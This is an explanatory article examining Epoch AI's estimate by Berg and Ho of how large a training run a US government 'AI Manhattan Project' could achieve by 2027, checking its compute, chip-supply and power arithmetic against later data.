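# Epoch AI's estimate of how large a US "AI Manhattan Project" could get

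## What did Epoch AI set out to estimate?

An "AI Manhattan Project" is a proposed US government programme to build the most capable AI systems, modelled on the wartime effort that produced the atomic bomb. In *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?*, Berg and Ho (2025) estimated that the largest single AI model such a programme could train by the end of 2027 would take about 2e29 FLOP (a 2 followed by 29 zeros). That is about 500 times the computation used to train xAI's Grok 3 (roughly 4e26 FLOP), the largest training run known when the paper came out in July 2025, and about 10,000 times the computation used to train OpenAI's GPT-4 (2.1e25 FLOP).

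Arden Berg, then an economics undergraduate at the University of Chicago, and Anson Ho, a senior researcher at Epoch AI, published the estimate in Epoch's newsletter, *Gradient Updates*, on 2 July 2025. Epoch AI is a nonprofit institute founded in 2021 that keeps public databases on AI models, chips and data centres. The newsletter's page says that posts reflect their authors' views, which the institute as a whole does not necessarily endorse. The 2e29 figure is therefore Berg and Ho's estimate rather than an institutional forecast, although it relies heavily on Epoch's data.

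### Counting computation

FLOP stands for floating-point operation. Our World in Data's *Computation used to train notable artificial intelligence systems, by domain* (2025) defines one FLOP as a single addition, subtraction, multiplication or division. A training run is the long computation in which a model processes a body of data and adjusts its internal numbers. Its size in FLOP is the peak speed of one chip, times the number of chips, times the share of peak speed they achieve, times the duration in seconds. Chip speed is measured in FLOP/s, or operations per second, which is easy to confuse with FLOP.

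Meta, for example, trained its 2024 model Llama 3.1 405B on 16,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 72 days, according to Epoch AI. An H100 can do about 1e15 operations per second in the 16-bit number format that Meta used, so at peak speed the whole cluster would have done about 1e26 FLOP in that time. Epoch estimates that the actual run used 4e25 FLOP, which means the chips achieved about 40% of their peak speed, a share that engineers call utilisation. Berg and Ho assume the same utilisation for their national project, whose training run would be 5,000 times as large as Meta's.

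Data centres hold chips of many makes and generations, so analysts count them in H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* compares each chip's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic with an H100's, so a chip twice as fast counts as two. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the largest known AI data centre held 1.5 million H100-equivalents in November 2026. Berg and Ho's project would use about 27 million.

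The main reasons to measure a national project by its largest training run are that training compute has tracked capability for years and that outsiders can estimate it. Epoch AI attributes a significant part of AI's recent improvement to growth in computing resources, and it estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. When a developer publishes nothing, Epoch estimates the compute from the number of chips and the length of the run or, failing that, from benchmark scores. In Epoch's own test of the benchmark method, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Epoch based its GPT-4 figure on hardware and duration but still rates it as low-precision. Its list of large models puts Grok 3 at 4.6e26 FLOP, slightly above the number that Berg and Ho used. Errors of this size hardly matter to a claim about a 500-fold increase.

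A more serious limit of the measure is that it counts only the final run and leaves out the experiments that come before it, which can cost more. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, while the company's yearly spending on research computing rose from about $5 billion to a projected $9 billion. The New York Times put the training of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at nearly an octillion (1e27) calculations, as relayed by Parekh (2026) in *AI*. That is little more than twice the figure for Grok 3. According to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, Anthropic stated that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 used no more than 1e26 FLOP. AI systems became far more capable between early 2025 and late 2026 without anything close to a proportional rise in the size of the final run. A run of 2e29 FLOP would still be some 200 times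 larger than GPT-6 Astra's, but that does not mean the resulting model would be 200 times as capable.

### Why the question was live

The idea of an AI Manhattan Project already had official backing when Berg and Ho wrote. The *2024 Report to Congress* of the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress on relations with China, was dated 19 November 2024. Its first of 32 recommendations was that Congress "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program" to race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the Commission described as systems that match or beat humans in all cognitive domains. The Commission asked Congress to let the executive branch sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and to fund those contracts. It also wanted the secretary of defense to give items in the AI supply chain a "DX" rating, the highest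 priority class for government orders, which obliges suppliers to fill those orders first. All 12 commissioners voted to approve the report.

The recommendation does not specify the project's size, either as a budget or as an amount of computing power. When Axios (2025) asked what the project would involve, commissioner Michael Kuiken said that it would have to be carried out through contracts with AI companies, and that the Commission had left the details to the executive branch. He added that the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme had also relied on contracts with industry.

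The Department of Energy, which descends in part from the original Manhattan Project, took up the comparison in 2025. "We're at the start of a new Manhattan Project," Energy Secretary Chris Wright said in February, in the US Department of Energy's *Secretary Wright Leads AI Collaboration Event from Oak Ridge National Lab* (2025). He was speaking at a one-day session where more than a thousand scientists from nine national laboratories tried out AI models with OpenAI. The department later invoked both the Manhattan Project and Apollo when it announced its Genesis Mission, a programme to apply AI to science. These comparisons don't commit the government to pooling the country's chips for one enormous training run.

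Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, described a much more literal version in *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay series that circulated widely among people who work on AI. In the chapter *IV. The Project*, he forecast "some form of government AGI project" by 2027 or 2028. He expected startling advances, and perhaps a frightening demonstration such as an AI that helps novices make bioweapons, to persuade Washington that AGI was close and was a military matter. He thought a joint venture of cloud providers, AI laboratories and the government, perhaps arranged through defence contracts, was likelier than nationalisation. In that scenario, the laboratories would "voluntarily" merge, Congress would appropriate trillions of dollars, and a core team of a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site.

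Aschenbrenner called his main claim descriptive, not normative, but in the same chapter he argued at length that private companies cannot protect their models from Chinese spies or be trusted with such power, and that a government project is the only sane option. His forecast is hard to separate from his advocacy, which is one reason a plain estimate of physical feasibility was useful.

### What counts as a national project

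Since nobody in government had specified the thing, Berg and Ho had to define it. Their national project has three features:

- The US government initiates it.
- It consolidates private AI resources, above all computing power, that are now spread over many companies.
- Its spending on compute reaches a share of US GDP similar to that of the Manhattan Project or the Apollo programme at its peak.

The third feature sets the budget. Berg and Ho put the Manhattan Project's peak spending at 0.4% of GDP, which would be about $122 billion a year in 2025, and Apollo's at 0.8%, or about $244 billion. They use the Apollo figure for their headline result. Aschenbrenner, in *IIIa. Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*, from *Situational Awareness*, gives 0.4% for both programmes, and a project with that budget could buy only half as many chips.

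Consolidation, the second feature, would let one training run use both existing and new chips. A large budget alone would still leave several companies with a cluster each.

Berg and Ho deliberately limit their question to whether the chips and electricity could be available in time, assuming ample money and political support. They do not settle how secret the project would be or how far it would rely on private firms, and they do not recommend or predict such a project. They also acknowledge leaving out some real obstacles. A government buying chips on this scale would push up their price, and a war over Taiwan, the crisis most likely to provoke a national project, would also threaten the supply of Nvidia's chips. The 2e29 figure is therefore an estimate of what a willing and well-funded government could physically do.

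### Earlier estimates

Epoch AI had already arrived at the figure of 2e29 FLOP in 2024, when it asked whether training compute could keep growing about fourfold a year until 2030 and concluded that runs of that size would probably be feasible by then. (Berg and Ho cite that study as having examined growth up to 3e29, but its conclusion was 2e29.) For each of four possible constraints, the 2024 researchers projected the supply in 2030, estimated how much of it a single developer could get, and calculated the largest run that amount would allow, assuming that runs last between two and nine months.

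| Constraint | Supply available to one developer by 2030 | Largest run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power at a single campus | 1 to 5 GW | 1e28 to 3e29 |
| Power spread over many sites | 2 to 45 GW | 2e28 to 2e30 |
| Chips | 20 to 400 million H100-equivalents | 1e29 to 5e30 |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6e28 to 2e32 |
| Latency | not a matter of supply | 3e30 to 1e32 |

A token is a small unit of data, such as a fragment of a word. Latency limits how fast training can go because parts of the computation have to happen one after another and each step takes some minimum time, so extra chips stop helping beyond a certain point. Epoch expected power to become the limiting factor first, and chips second.

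In that study, Epoch assumed that the best-supplied company would hold about 33% of US power capacity for AI data centres and could devote about 80% of its holding to one training run, or 26% of the total. A national project that controlled all the capacity could in principle use nearly four times as much. Berg and Ho examine only power and chips, but data could also limit the project, since pooling chips does not produce more text. Epoch's range for the largest run that data would allow in 2030 starts at 6e28 FLOP, below the 2e29 FLOP that Berg and Ho estimate for 2027. Most of that range is so far above 2e29 that data may well not be a constraint, but Berg and Ho give no argument for this.

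Epoch AI's estimate mainly adds a date to the 2024 study. Epoch puts the project about two years ahead of the trend, but that lead is quite sensitive to how fast training compute would have grown without the project. At fourfold growth a year, a 500-fold increase takes about four and a half years, so a trend starting from Grok 3 in February 2025 would reach 2e29 FLOP in the second half of 2029. At the fivefold rate that Epoch now reports, the trend would get there around the end of 2028, and the project's lead would shrink to about a year.

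Berg and Ho also compare their result with Aschenbrenner's. They find that a data centre of the scale expected for roughly 2028 could train a model about ten times larger than he had estimated, and they attribute the difference to newer data. His table of training clusters in *Situational Awareness* shows a gap of about that size. For about 2028, it lists a cluster a thousand times larger than GPT-4's, with around 10 million H100-equivalents and 10 GW of power. A thousand times GPT-4's training compute is 2.1e28 FLOP, about a tenth of Berg and Ho's 2e29. Their figure corresponds to his cluster for about 2030, which needs 100 million H100-equivalents, costs over $1 trillion and draws 100 GW, more than a fifth of US electricity production. He wondered whether that cluster might take "a national consortium".

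The explanation of the gap is less convincing. Berg and Ho's 27 million H100-equivalents are only 2.7 times Aschenbrenner's 10 million, so additional hardware accounts for less than half of the factor of ten, measured in orders of magnitude. The rest comes from how much computation each chip is assumed to perform. Aschenbrenner scaled up in proportion from GPT-4, which he equated with 10,000 H100s. If that run lasted about 100 days, as is commonly supposed, each H100-equivalent averaged about 2.4e14 operations per second. Berg and Ho assume 40% of the H100's 8-bit peak, or about 8e14, which is 3.3 times as much. Together, the factors of 2.7 and 3.3 give about nine, nearly the whole difference.

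The assumption of 8-bit training is reasonable, and Epoch had also made it for 2030. But it concerns number formats and efficiency, and doesn't show how many chips the country can buy. Aschenbrenner's entries are also rounded to the nearest power of ten, and he said his trillion-dollar cluster might deliver half an order of magnitude more than the table shows. The two estimates disagree mainly about electricity. He assumes 1 kW for each H100-equivalent, while Berg and Ho's total of 7.4 GW comes to about 0.27 kW per H100-equivalent.

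## How does a share of GDP become a training run?

Berg and Ho estimate the size of the training run in two ways. They first calculate how much computing power an Apollo-sized budget would buy, which gives 1.2e29 FLOP. They then assume that a single project gets all the computing power Nvidia was already on course to sell to American companies, which gives 3e29 FLOP. Their headline figure of 2e29 FLOP lies between the two.

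### From a budget to FLOP

The budget route is one multiplication:

0.8 × (1 + 1.3 + 1.3²) × $244 billion × 2.2e10 FLOP/s per dollar × 100 days × 0.4 × 2 = 1.2e29 FLOP

The 100 days must be in seconds (8.64 million) for the units to match. The steps below show the calculation one factor at a time.

| Factor | Value | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly budget at Apollo's share of GDP | $244 billion | $244 billion a year |
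| Share of the budget that buys hardware | 0.8 | $195 billion a year |
| Three years of purchases, with better chips each year | 1 + 1.3 + 1.69 = 3.99 | worth $779 billion at the first year's prices |
| Price-performance in FP16 | 2.2e10 FLOP/s per dollar | 1.7e22 FLOP/s |
| Gain from using FP8 | 2 | 3.4e22 FLOP/s |
| Utilisation | 0.4 | 1.4e22 FLOP/s |
| Duration | 8.64e6 seconds | 1.2e29 FLOP |

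FP16 and FP8 are the 16-bit and 8-bit number formats, and a chip does about twice as many operations per second in FP8. The price-performance figure is for the H100, which does about 989 trillion FP16 operations per second, so it implies a price of roughly $45,000 per chip. The 1.3 means that a dollar buys 30% more speed each year. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) gives the same figure as the historical rate. A dollar spent in the third year therefore buys 1.69 times as much speed as one spent in the first. Altogether the money buys about 17 million H100-equivalents.

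Training compute is proportional to the budget, so a Manhattan-sized project, with half the money, would support a training run of about 6e28 FLOP. That is 150 times the compute used to train Grok 3 and about 2,800 times that used for GPT-4.

### From Nvidia's sales to FLOP

For the second route, Berg and Ho first value the AI hardware already in the United States at $99 billion. They take Nvidia's data-centre revenue for 2023 and 2024, multiply it by the US share of the world's AI computing power, and write the hardware off evenly over four years. Repeating this calculation gives a remaining value of about $98 billion at the end of 2024. The inputs are Nvidia's data-centre revenue of $47.5 billion in fiscal 2024 and $115.3 billion in fiscal 2025, according to Epoch AI, and a US share of about 75%, from the dataset behind *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025).

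Berg and Ho then extrapolate Nvidia's revenue, hold the US share constant, and estimate about $230 billion of further hardware a year. Old and new hardware together come to 27 million H100-equivalents. At the prices in the budget route, the same money would buy closer to 23 million, so for the sales route Berg and Ho must have assumed somewhat cheaper chips or put more of the spending in the later years, when chips are better value. The difference is small compared with the other uncertainties.

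The count includes only Nvidia chips. Berg and Ho say that Google's own chips, called TPUs, made up about a quarter of AI computing capacity in mid-2024. Adding them would, if anything, raise the total, but they judge that it would not change the conclusion.

### Checking the arithmetic

Some of Berg and Ho's numbers do not follow from their own inputs. The clearest case is their figure of 3e29 FLOP. If 27 million H100-equivalents run for 100 days in FP8 at 40% utilisation, they perform about 1.85e29 FLOP. Reaching 3e29 would take 65% utilisation or a 162-day run. Berg and Ho publish no formula for this step, so the cause of the discrepancy is unclear. It does not affect their headline figure of 2e29, because the corrected value rounds to the same number.

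The 1.2e29 run from the budget calculation is about 5,700 times the size of GPT-4, not about 10,000 times as Epoch AI describes it. The 10,000-fold figure is fair for the headline run of 2e29, which is about 9,500 times the size of GPT-4.

Timing matters more, because both routes count three years of purchases, but a 100-day run that ends on 31 December 2027 has to begin in late September and would miss chips bought after that. New chips also take time to install. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, reported an installation time of about three months in May 2025, though Epoch says this had fallen to weeks by the end of that year. These delays have a large effect because the stock of chips is growing about 2.5-fold a year, so much of it is always very new. Leaving out the final 100 days of purchases lowers the sales route's estimate from 1.85e29 to about 1.4e29, and a three-month installation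 period lowers it further, to about 1.1e29. A run on all 27 million chips would finish around July 2028.

The assumption of 40% utilisation is weakly supported. Meta reached 40% of peak FP16 throughput when training Llama 3.1. Berg and Ho apply the same percentage to the FP8 peak, which is twice as high, but offer no evidence that an FP8 run on a much larger cluster would do as well. At 30% utilisation, the 27 million chips would perform 1.4e29 FLOP.

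Epoch AI's own assumptions support "somewhat over 1e29 by the end of 2027" better than 2e29. That is still around 300 times Grok 3's training compute. Training runs have been doubling in size about every half a year, so the factor of two matters a good deal for how far ahead the project would be, but very little for whether such a run is physically possible.

### Most of the gain comes from pooling

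The budget route gives $195 billion a year for hardware, and the sales route gives about $230 billion a year in purchases by American companies without a national project. Berg and Ho mention the match only briefly, as support for their budget figure, but it is the most important result in the post. By mid-2025 the industry was already on course to spend at Apollo's level, so a government that spent the same amount would be roughly replacing private money, while adding control over all the chips at once.

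Three factors roughly account for the 500-fold increase over Grok 3. Under Berg and Ho's assumptions about duration and utilisation, but in FP16, Grok 3's 4e26 FLOP would take about 117,000 H100s. At $45,000 each, the $99 billion of existing hardware is equivalent to about 2.2 million H100s, 19 times as many. The stock then grows 12-fold, to 27 million, and FP8 doubles the speed. Multiplying 19, 12 and 2 gives about 460.

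The 12-fold growth would happen without the project, and any company can switch to FP8. Only the factor of 19 depends on the project. Berg and Ho say in a note that consolidation would multiply the computing power of the largest project by four to five if the project devoted the same fraction of its chips to its largest run as companies do. The remaining factor of about four comes from assuming instead that every chip in the pool works on one run for 100 days, leaving none for experiments or for answering users' questions.

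### Two years ahead of what?

Berg and Ho describe the 1.2e29 run as "around 2 years ahead of schedule", but don't say which schedule they mean. Measured against the trend from Grok 3, the lead depends on which of the above run sizes the project completes by the end of 2027. The dates in brackets are when the trend would reach each size.

| Run (FLOP) | Where it comes from | Lead at 4× a year | Lead at 5× a year |
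|---|---|---|---|
| 6e28 | Manhattan-level budget | 9 months (trend: September 2028) | 3 months (March 2028) |
| 1.2e29 | Apollo-level budget | 15 months (April 2029) | 8 months (September 2028) |
| 2e29 | Headline | 19 months (August 2029) | 12 months (end of 2028) |
| 3e29 | Sales route as published | 23 months (November 2029) | 15 months (March 2029) |

Only the 3e29 run is close to two years ahead, and the 3e29 figure comes from faulty arithmetic. Berg and Ho make the two-year claim about a different run, which is about a year ahead.

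Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers hub*, from late 2025, gives a more favorable comparison. It estimates that if the trend in training runs held, the largest run two years later could use around 2.5 million H100-equivalents. A project with 27 million would have 11 times as many at about the same date, which is equivalent to 18 to 21 months of growth. Taken together, these comparisons suggest that the project would be roughly a year and a half ahead of the trend.

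The largest training runs may have since fallen behind the trend, which implied runs of about 4e27 to 5e27 FLOP by September 2026. The New York Times's figure for GPT-6 Astra, nearly 1e27, is a fifth to a quarter of that. GPT-6 Astra may be the largest training run so far, but nobody outside the companies can be sure, and Epoch AI cautions that its data on closed models are limited after early 2025. If 1e27 was the frontier in the autumn of 2026, renewed growth of four to five times a year would not reach 2e29 until the first half of 2030, and the project's lead would be two years or more after all. That lead would be less impressive than it sounds, because the companies would have chosen to use their computing power for something other than one enormous run.

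Berg and Ho also make a more modest claim, that consolidation alone would move scaling forward by about a year. Pooling would give the largest project four to five times as much computing power, and the largest runs grow by the same factor each year. The factor depends on which organisation counts as the largest project. Epoch estimates that 12 to 16 million H100-equivalents were operating worldwide at the end of 2025, of which the United States probably had 9 to 12 million. OpenAI was using about 1.7 million, so pooling would have multiplied its computing power by five to seven. Google owned about 4 million in operation, so its factor would have been about three.

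The factor is also shrinking, because the leading laboratories are growing faster than the industry. In Epoch's example, two companies together start with 20% of the world's computing power and increase that share by a third each year. They would hold 40% after two and a half years and about 80% within five. If OpenAI keeps outgrowing the industry until the end of 2027, pooling would by then multiply its computing power by only three or four.

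### What the industry has bought since

Companies have bought chips faster than Berg and Ho projected. According to Epoch, chips sold worldwide totaled about 12 million H100-equivalents by mid-2025, 16 million by September and 20 million by December. Li reports in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the total grew 2.6-fold in a year, which puts it at around 31 million in mid-2026. Broadcom, which makes Google's TPUs, shipped another 2 million H100-equivalents in its third fiscal quarter of 2026, twice as many as in the previous quarter, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

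Using customs records, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that about 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. On that share, the United States had about 22 million H100-equivalents in mid-2026 and passed 27 million around September, more than a year before Berg and Ho's deadline. Most of the estimates in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* could be off by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction, which would move that date by about five months at the present rate of growth. The figures also include chips that companies have received but not yet switched on, so the number of chips running probably reaches 27 million closer to the end of 2026.

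This comparison makes the industry look slightly further ahead than it is, because it includes chips from every major maker, while Berg and Ho counted only Nvidia's. Nvidia's chips account for just over 60% of the world total, according to Epoch AI. If the proportion is similar in the United States, Nvidia's chips alone will pass 27 million there in the spring of 2027, still well before the deadline.

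The computing power that chipmakers add each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023, and Epoch AI finds no statistically significant sign of a further slowdown. If the total grows another 2.6-fold by mid-2027, the United States will have about 58 million H100-equivalents. A project that had all of them installed by September could perform about 4e29 FLOP by the end of that year, twice the headline figure, even allowing for the timing problem.

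In May 2026 Epoch expected worldwide capital spending on AI to approach an annual rate of $1 trillion that year, or about 3% of US GDP. If spending is divided among countries in the same way as chips, the US share is a little over 2% of GDP, compared with the Apollo program's peak of 0.8%. At the prices in Berg and Ho's formula, an Apollo-sized budget in 2026 would buy between 5 and 6 million H100-equivalents, while the world bought about 19 million in the year to mid-2026. In 2025 a government could have matched the industry with an Apollo-sized budget. It would now need about three times as much, or the legal power to direct chips that others have paid for.

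### Who uses the chips

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. The US government could get most of the country's chips by dealing with these five companies.

AI chip use is more spread out. The table shows estimates from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) for five leading developers in December 2025. The last column compares them with 16 million H100-equivalents in operation worldwide, the higher of Epoch's two figures.

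| Developer | H100-equivalents in use | 90% range | Share of world total |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million | 6% |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million | 4% |

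The five together used about 6.1 million chips, or 38%. With the lower figure of 12 million in operation, their share would be about half. The world's other chips do work such as ranking Instagram posts, serving Google's cloud customers and running smaller developers' models.

OpenAI and Anthropic have taken on much more computing power since. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on computing in 2026, three times as much as in 2025, and Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter. Anthropic also agreed to rent all of SpaceXAI's Colossus 1 data centre, which has about 300,000 H100-equivalents. In May, Epoch thought OpenAI and Anthropic might each roughly quadruple their computing power over the year, which would leave OpenAI with about 7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026.

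Even inside these companies, final training runs use only a small part of the chips. In 2025, OpenAI used about half of its computing power to serve its products, which have around a billion users, and the other half for research and development. Research and development took a larger share in 2024, but Epoch AI estimates that most of that share went to experiments.

Berg and Ho's project would need all of this to stop for 100 days. A government might instead take only the chips that the five leading developers use for research and development. If the others divide their chips between R&D and other uses as OpenAI does, that was about 3 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, or a fifth of the world's operating total. A run a fifth the size of the headline one would use 4e28 FLOP, which is 100 times the training compute of Grok 3 and would put the project at most a few months ahead of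 the trend.

The chips are also spread across many sites. Cottier (2026) reports in *Largest AI Data Center* that the record for the largest single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Epoch AI expects the largest site by the start of 2028 to be Meta's Hyperion, with 3.7 million H100-equivalents. That is about a seventh of what Berg and Ho's project would have to run together.

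## Could one site be given enough power?

Berg and Ho conclude that electricity would not limit the project, even if every chip were on one site. They test a single site because it is the worst case, since all the power must be brought to one place, while a run spread over many sites can draw on many local grids. They estimate that the site would need 7.4 GW, which is probably too low by a factor of about two and a half. Their plans for supplying one site by the end of 2027 fall well short of the higher figure. The training run may still be feasible, because it doesn't have to happen on one site.

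### How they get 7.4 GW

Nvidia rates its standard server with eight H100s at 10,200 watts, or 1,275 watts per chip. The rest of the calculation appears to go as follows.

| Step | Factor | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 27 million H100-equivalents at 1,275 W each | | 34.4 GW |
| Cooling and other building loads | × 1.1 | 37.9 GW |
| Utilisation | × 0.4 | 15.1 GW |
| Chips more efficient than the H100 | ÷ 2.05 | 7.4 GW |

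The 1.1 is the power usage effectiveness, a data centre's total power divided by the power of its computing equipment. For the last step, Berg and Ho assume that hardware becomes 40% more energy efficient each year and that every chip is typical of the year it ships. They list these inputs without a formula, so the 2.05 is a reconstruction of the average efficiency gain needed to get 7.4 GW from their inputs. It equals slightly more than two years of improvement at that rate, which is reasonable for a fleet bought mostly in 2026 and 2027.

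For comparison, Epoch AI puts New York City's average power consumption at 5.7 GW, with a peak of about double that, and the capacity of the world's largest nuclear plant at 7.1 GW.

### The factor of 0.4

The utilisation step looks like a mistake. Utilisation describes how fast the chips compute, so it belongs in the calculation of FLOP. A chip that reaches 40% of its peak speed spends much of the remaining time moving data or waiting for other chips, and it still draws most of its rated power. Without the factor of 0.4, the same inputs give 18.5 GW, a recalculated figure that does not appear in the post.

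Berg and Ho probably multiplied by 0.4, though their formula is unpublished. Without that step, the average chip would have to be 5.1 times as efficient as an H100 to bring the total down to 7.4 GW. That would take nearly five years of progress at the rate they use, and part of the fleet would be chips already installed in 2025.

Measurements support the higher figure. Latif, Newkirk and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Measurements of AI Training Power Demand on a GPU-Accelerated Node*, metered an eight-H100 server at Brookhaven National Laboratory while it trained several models. With a language model, the server drew a median of 7.9 kW, or 78% of its rating, and at most 8.4 kW. A stress test meant to load every component barely exceeded that. The server drew only 4.7 kW, less than half its rating, when it trained an image classifier on small batches, but its chips were then busy only 36%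 of the time on average, compared with 93% for the language model. A large training run normally keeps its chips busy almost constantly, even when it achieves 40% of their peak speed.

A single server might not be representative of a large cluster, so *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models* (Newkirk, Fernandez and colleagues, 2025) added data from training runs on many servers at once. Even intensive workloads averaged no more than 76% of the rating. At 76%, the national project would draw about 14 GW on average. Its peak would be around 15 GW, based on the highest reading at Brookhaven. But according to Latif and colleagues, designers usually provide for the full rating, so the project would still need 18.5 GW.

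A later Epoch AI paper, *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, leaves utilisation out of its power calculation. It estimates that 10 GW would run about 51,000 racks of Nvidia's GB200 chips, and applies a utilisation of 30% only when working out how much training those racks could do. On its assumptions, 27 million H100-equivalents would need about 29 GW, partly because it allows more power for cooling than Berg and Ho do.

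Berg and Ho's post carried no correction as of August 2026, and neither author appears to have addressed the point publicly.

### What real data centres use

As an independent check, the table scales real sites up to 27 million H100-equivalents. All the power figures except OpenAI's cover only computing equipment (IT power), so the last column adds Berg and Ho's 10% for cooling and other loads.

| Site or fleet | Power | H100-equivalents | Scaled to 27 million |
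|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, all sites, end of 2025 | 1.9 GW | 1.7 million | 30 GW |
| New Carlisle (Amazon, for Anthropic), November 2026 | 1.04 GW | 0.82 million | 38 GW |
| Colossus 2 (SpaceXAI), November 2026 | 1.25 GW | 1.48 million | 25 GW |
| Stargate Abilene (Oracle, for OpenAI), November 2026 | 0.82 GW | 1.02 million | 24 GW |
| Hyperion (Meta), planned for 2028 | 1.63 GW | 3.7 million | 13 GW |

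The OpenAI figures come from Epoch AI's study of who uses the world's chips, and the figures for the three operating sites come from Epoch's data-centre database. Hyperion's planned power comes from Epoch's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), while its computing power is an older projection from June. Epoch's estimates of a site's power are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time.

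Chips bought in 2027 will be more efficient than those running today. Another year of 40% improvement would lower the Colossus 2 figure from 25 GW to 18 GW, and two years would lower OpenAI's from 30 GW to 15 GW. Even a fleet as efficient as Hyperion, the most favourable case, would need 1.8 times Berg and Ho's figure. A real fleet would also include many older chips, so 18.5 GW seems about right.

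No site close to this size is on the way. The largest that Epoch AI tracks is Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin, which should reach about 2.3 GW of IT power in the second quarter of 2028. Some plans have shrunk. A site in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, had been due to become the world's largest in late 2027, but in October 2026 its projection fell from 3.7 million H100-equivalents to 2.3 million, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates*.

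The record for power at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Starting from Colossus 2, that trend would reach Berg and Ho's original 7.4 GW around the end of 2028 and the corrected 18.5 GW around the start of 2030. A white paper that Epoch AI wrote with EPRI, an electricity research institute, forecasts that the largest training runs will draw 4 to 16 GW by 2030. The original figure is within that range but for a date three years earlier, and the corrected figure is above it.

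### Finding the electricity

Berg and Ho offer two ways to supply the 7.4 GW the project would need. The first is new gas plants. Developers planned to install 8.8 GW of gas-fired capacity in 2027 that had not been planned in 2021, much of it already intended for data centres. Berg and Ho argue that the government could concentrate this capacity in one place, since small regions have hosted around 10 GW of generation before. They estimate the cost at about $8 billion, low enough that the project could pay a large premium for speed.

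To get the equipment in time, the government would invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets it put its own orders first and direct private industry for national defence. It used the Act more than 100 times during the COVID pandemic. The Manhattan Project had similar priority, with a rating of AAA.

The second way is to expand a site already under development and requisition power from nearby plants, which Berg and Ho say the Act also allows. They consider Abilene in Texas, where they assumed 3.4 GW was planned, and Homer City in Pennsylvania, with 4.5 GW. Bringing either up to 7.4 GW would take a few per cent of the state's generating capacity, and they expect residents would hardly notice.

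Neither plan would supply 18.5 GW. The new gas capacity would cover less than half, and any plant finished after September 2027 would come too late for the start of the run. Berg and Ho name three large plants within about 250 miles of Abilene, with a combined 5.8 GW. Adding all three to the planned 3.4 GW gives 9.2 GW. The same calculation for Homer City, with two nearby plants, gives 8.2 GW. To reach 18.5 GW, the project would have to take about 10% of Texas's generating capacity or 29% of Pennsylvania's, enough for residents to notice.

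Bringing in power from distant plants would also require two or three transmission corridors, since even the highest-capacity ones in the United States carry only 6 to 7 GW each over long distances, according to Epoch AI. The alternative is to generate power on site, which at this scale requires a major gas pipeline. In 2025 Epoch knew of no planned AI data centre with more than 1 GW of off-grid power. Uptime Intelligence's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) reports that the largest proposals are now multi-gigawatt campuses whose developers intend to build and run their own off-grid supply. The turbines for such projects are hard to obtain, though.

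Cost is the smallest obstacle. At Berg and Ho's prices, 18.5 GW of gas plant would cost around $20 billion, about 8% of one year's Apollo-sized budget. Turbines are harder to get. Patel (2026), in *Ansaldo Returns to U.S. Gas Turbine Market*, describes an equipment shortage, with GE Vernova, Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi Power expanding production to keep up with demand. A priority order would put the project first in line, but in the short run it would mostly take turbines from other buyers, many of them presumably building data centres whose chips the project would also need.

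The government already uses the Defense Production Act for electricity, though in a much milder way than requisitioning a nuclear plant. Boudreau (2026) reported in October, in *DOE turns to defense funds to squeeze more from power grid*, that the Department of Energy is drawing on funds under the Act to get more out of the existing grid.

Berg and Ho concede that power is harder to speed up than the rest of the project. xAI built its first Colossus cluster in just over four months, when 16 months would have been impressive, but plants of more than 3 GW have historically taken around five years. Berg and Ho expect government backing to shorten that time a great deal, and cite a huge gas-fired building programme in Egypt as evidence that it can. It might, but a five-year project begun when they wrote would finish in mid-2030. The government would therefore have had to cut the usual time by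 more than half, for a supply two and a half times as large as Berg and Ho thought necessary.

### Training across several sites

Power at a single site matters much less if the training run can be spread across several sites. The companies that buy the 27 million chips have to find power for them whether or not there is a national project. Epoch AI's database, which is far from complete, covers 99 AI data centres, most of them in the United States, with a combined capacity of 20.4 GW, including cooling. Epoch AI also reports that OpenAI alone expects a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027. The country will probably have enough power for the project's chips, but it will be spread across many places, so moving the chips to one site would mean finding power for them a second time.

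Epoch AI worked out in detail how a 10 GW training run of 5e28 FLOP could be spread across many sites. It imagines 23 data centres in the eastern half of the country, each near a gas plant with 300 to 800 MW to spare, joined in a ring by 4,800 km of dedicated optical fibre. Every site holds a copy of the model. At each step, the sites divide up a batch of data, and each calculates how the model's internal numbers should change to fit its share. They then combine their results and update all the copies identically.

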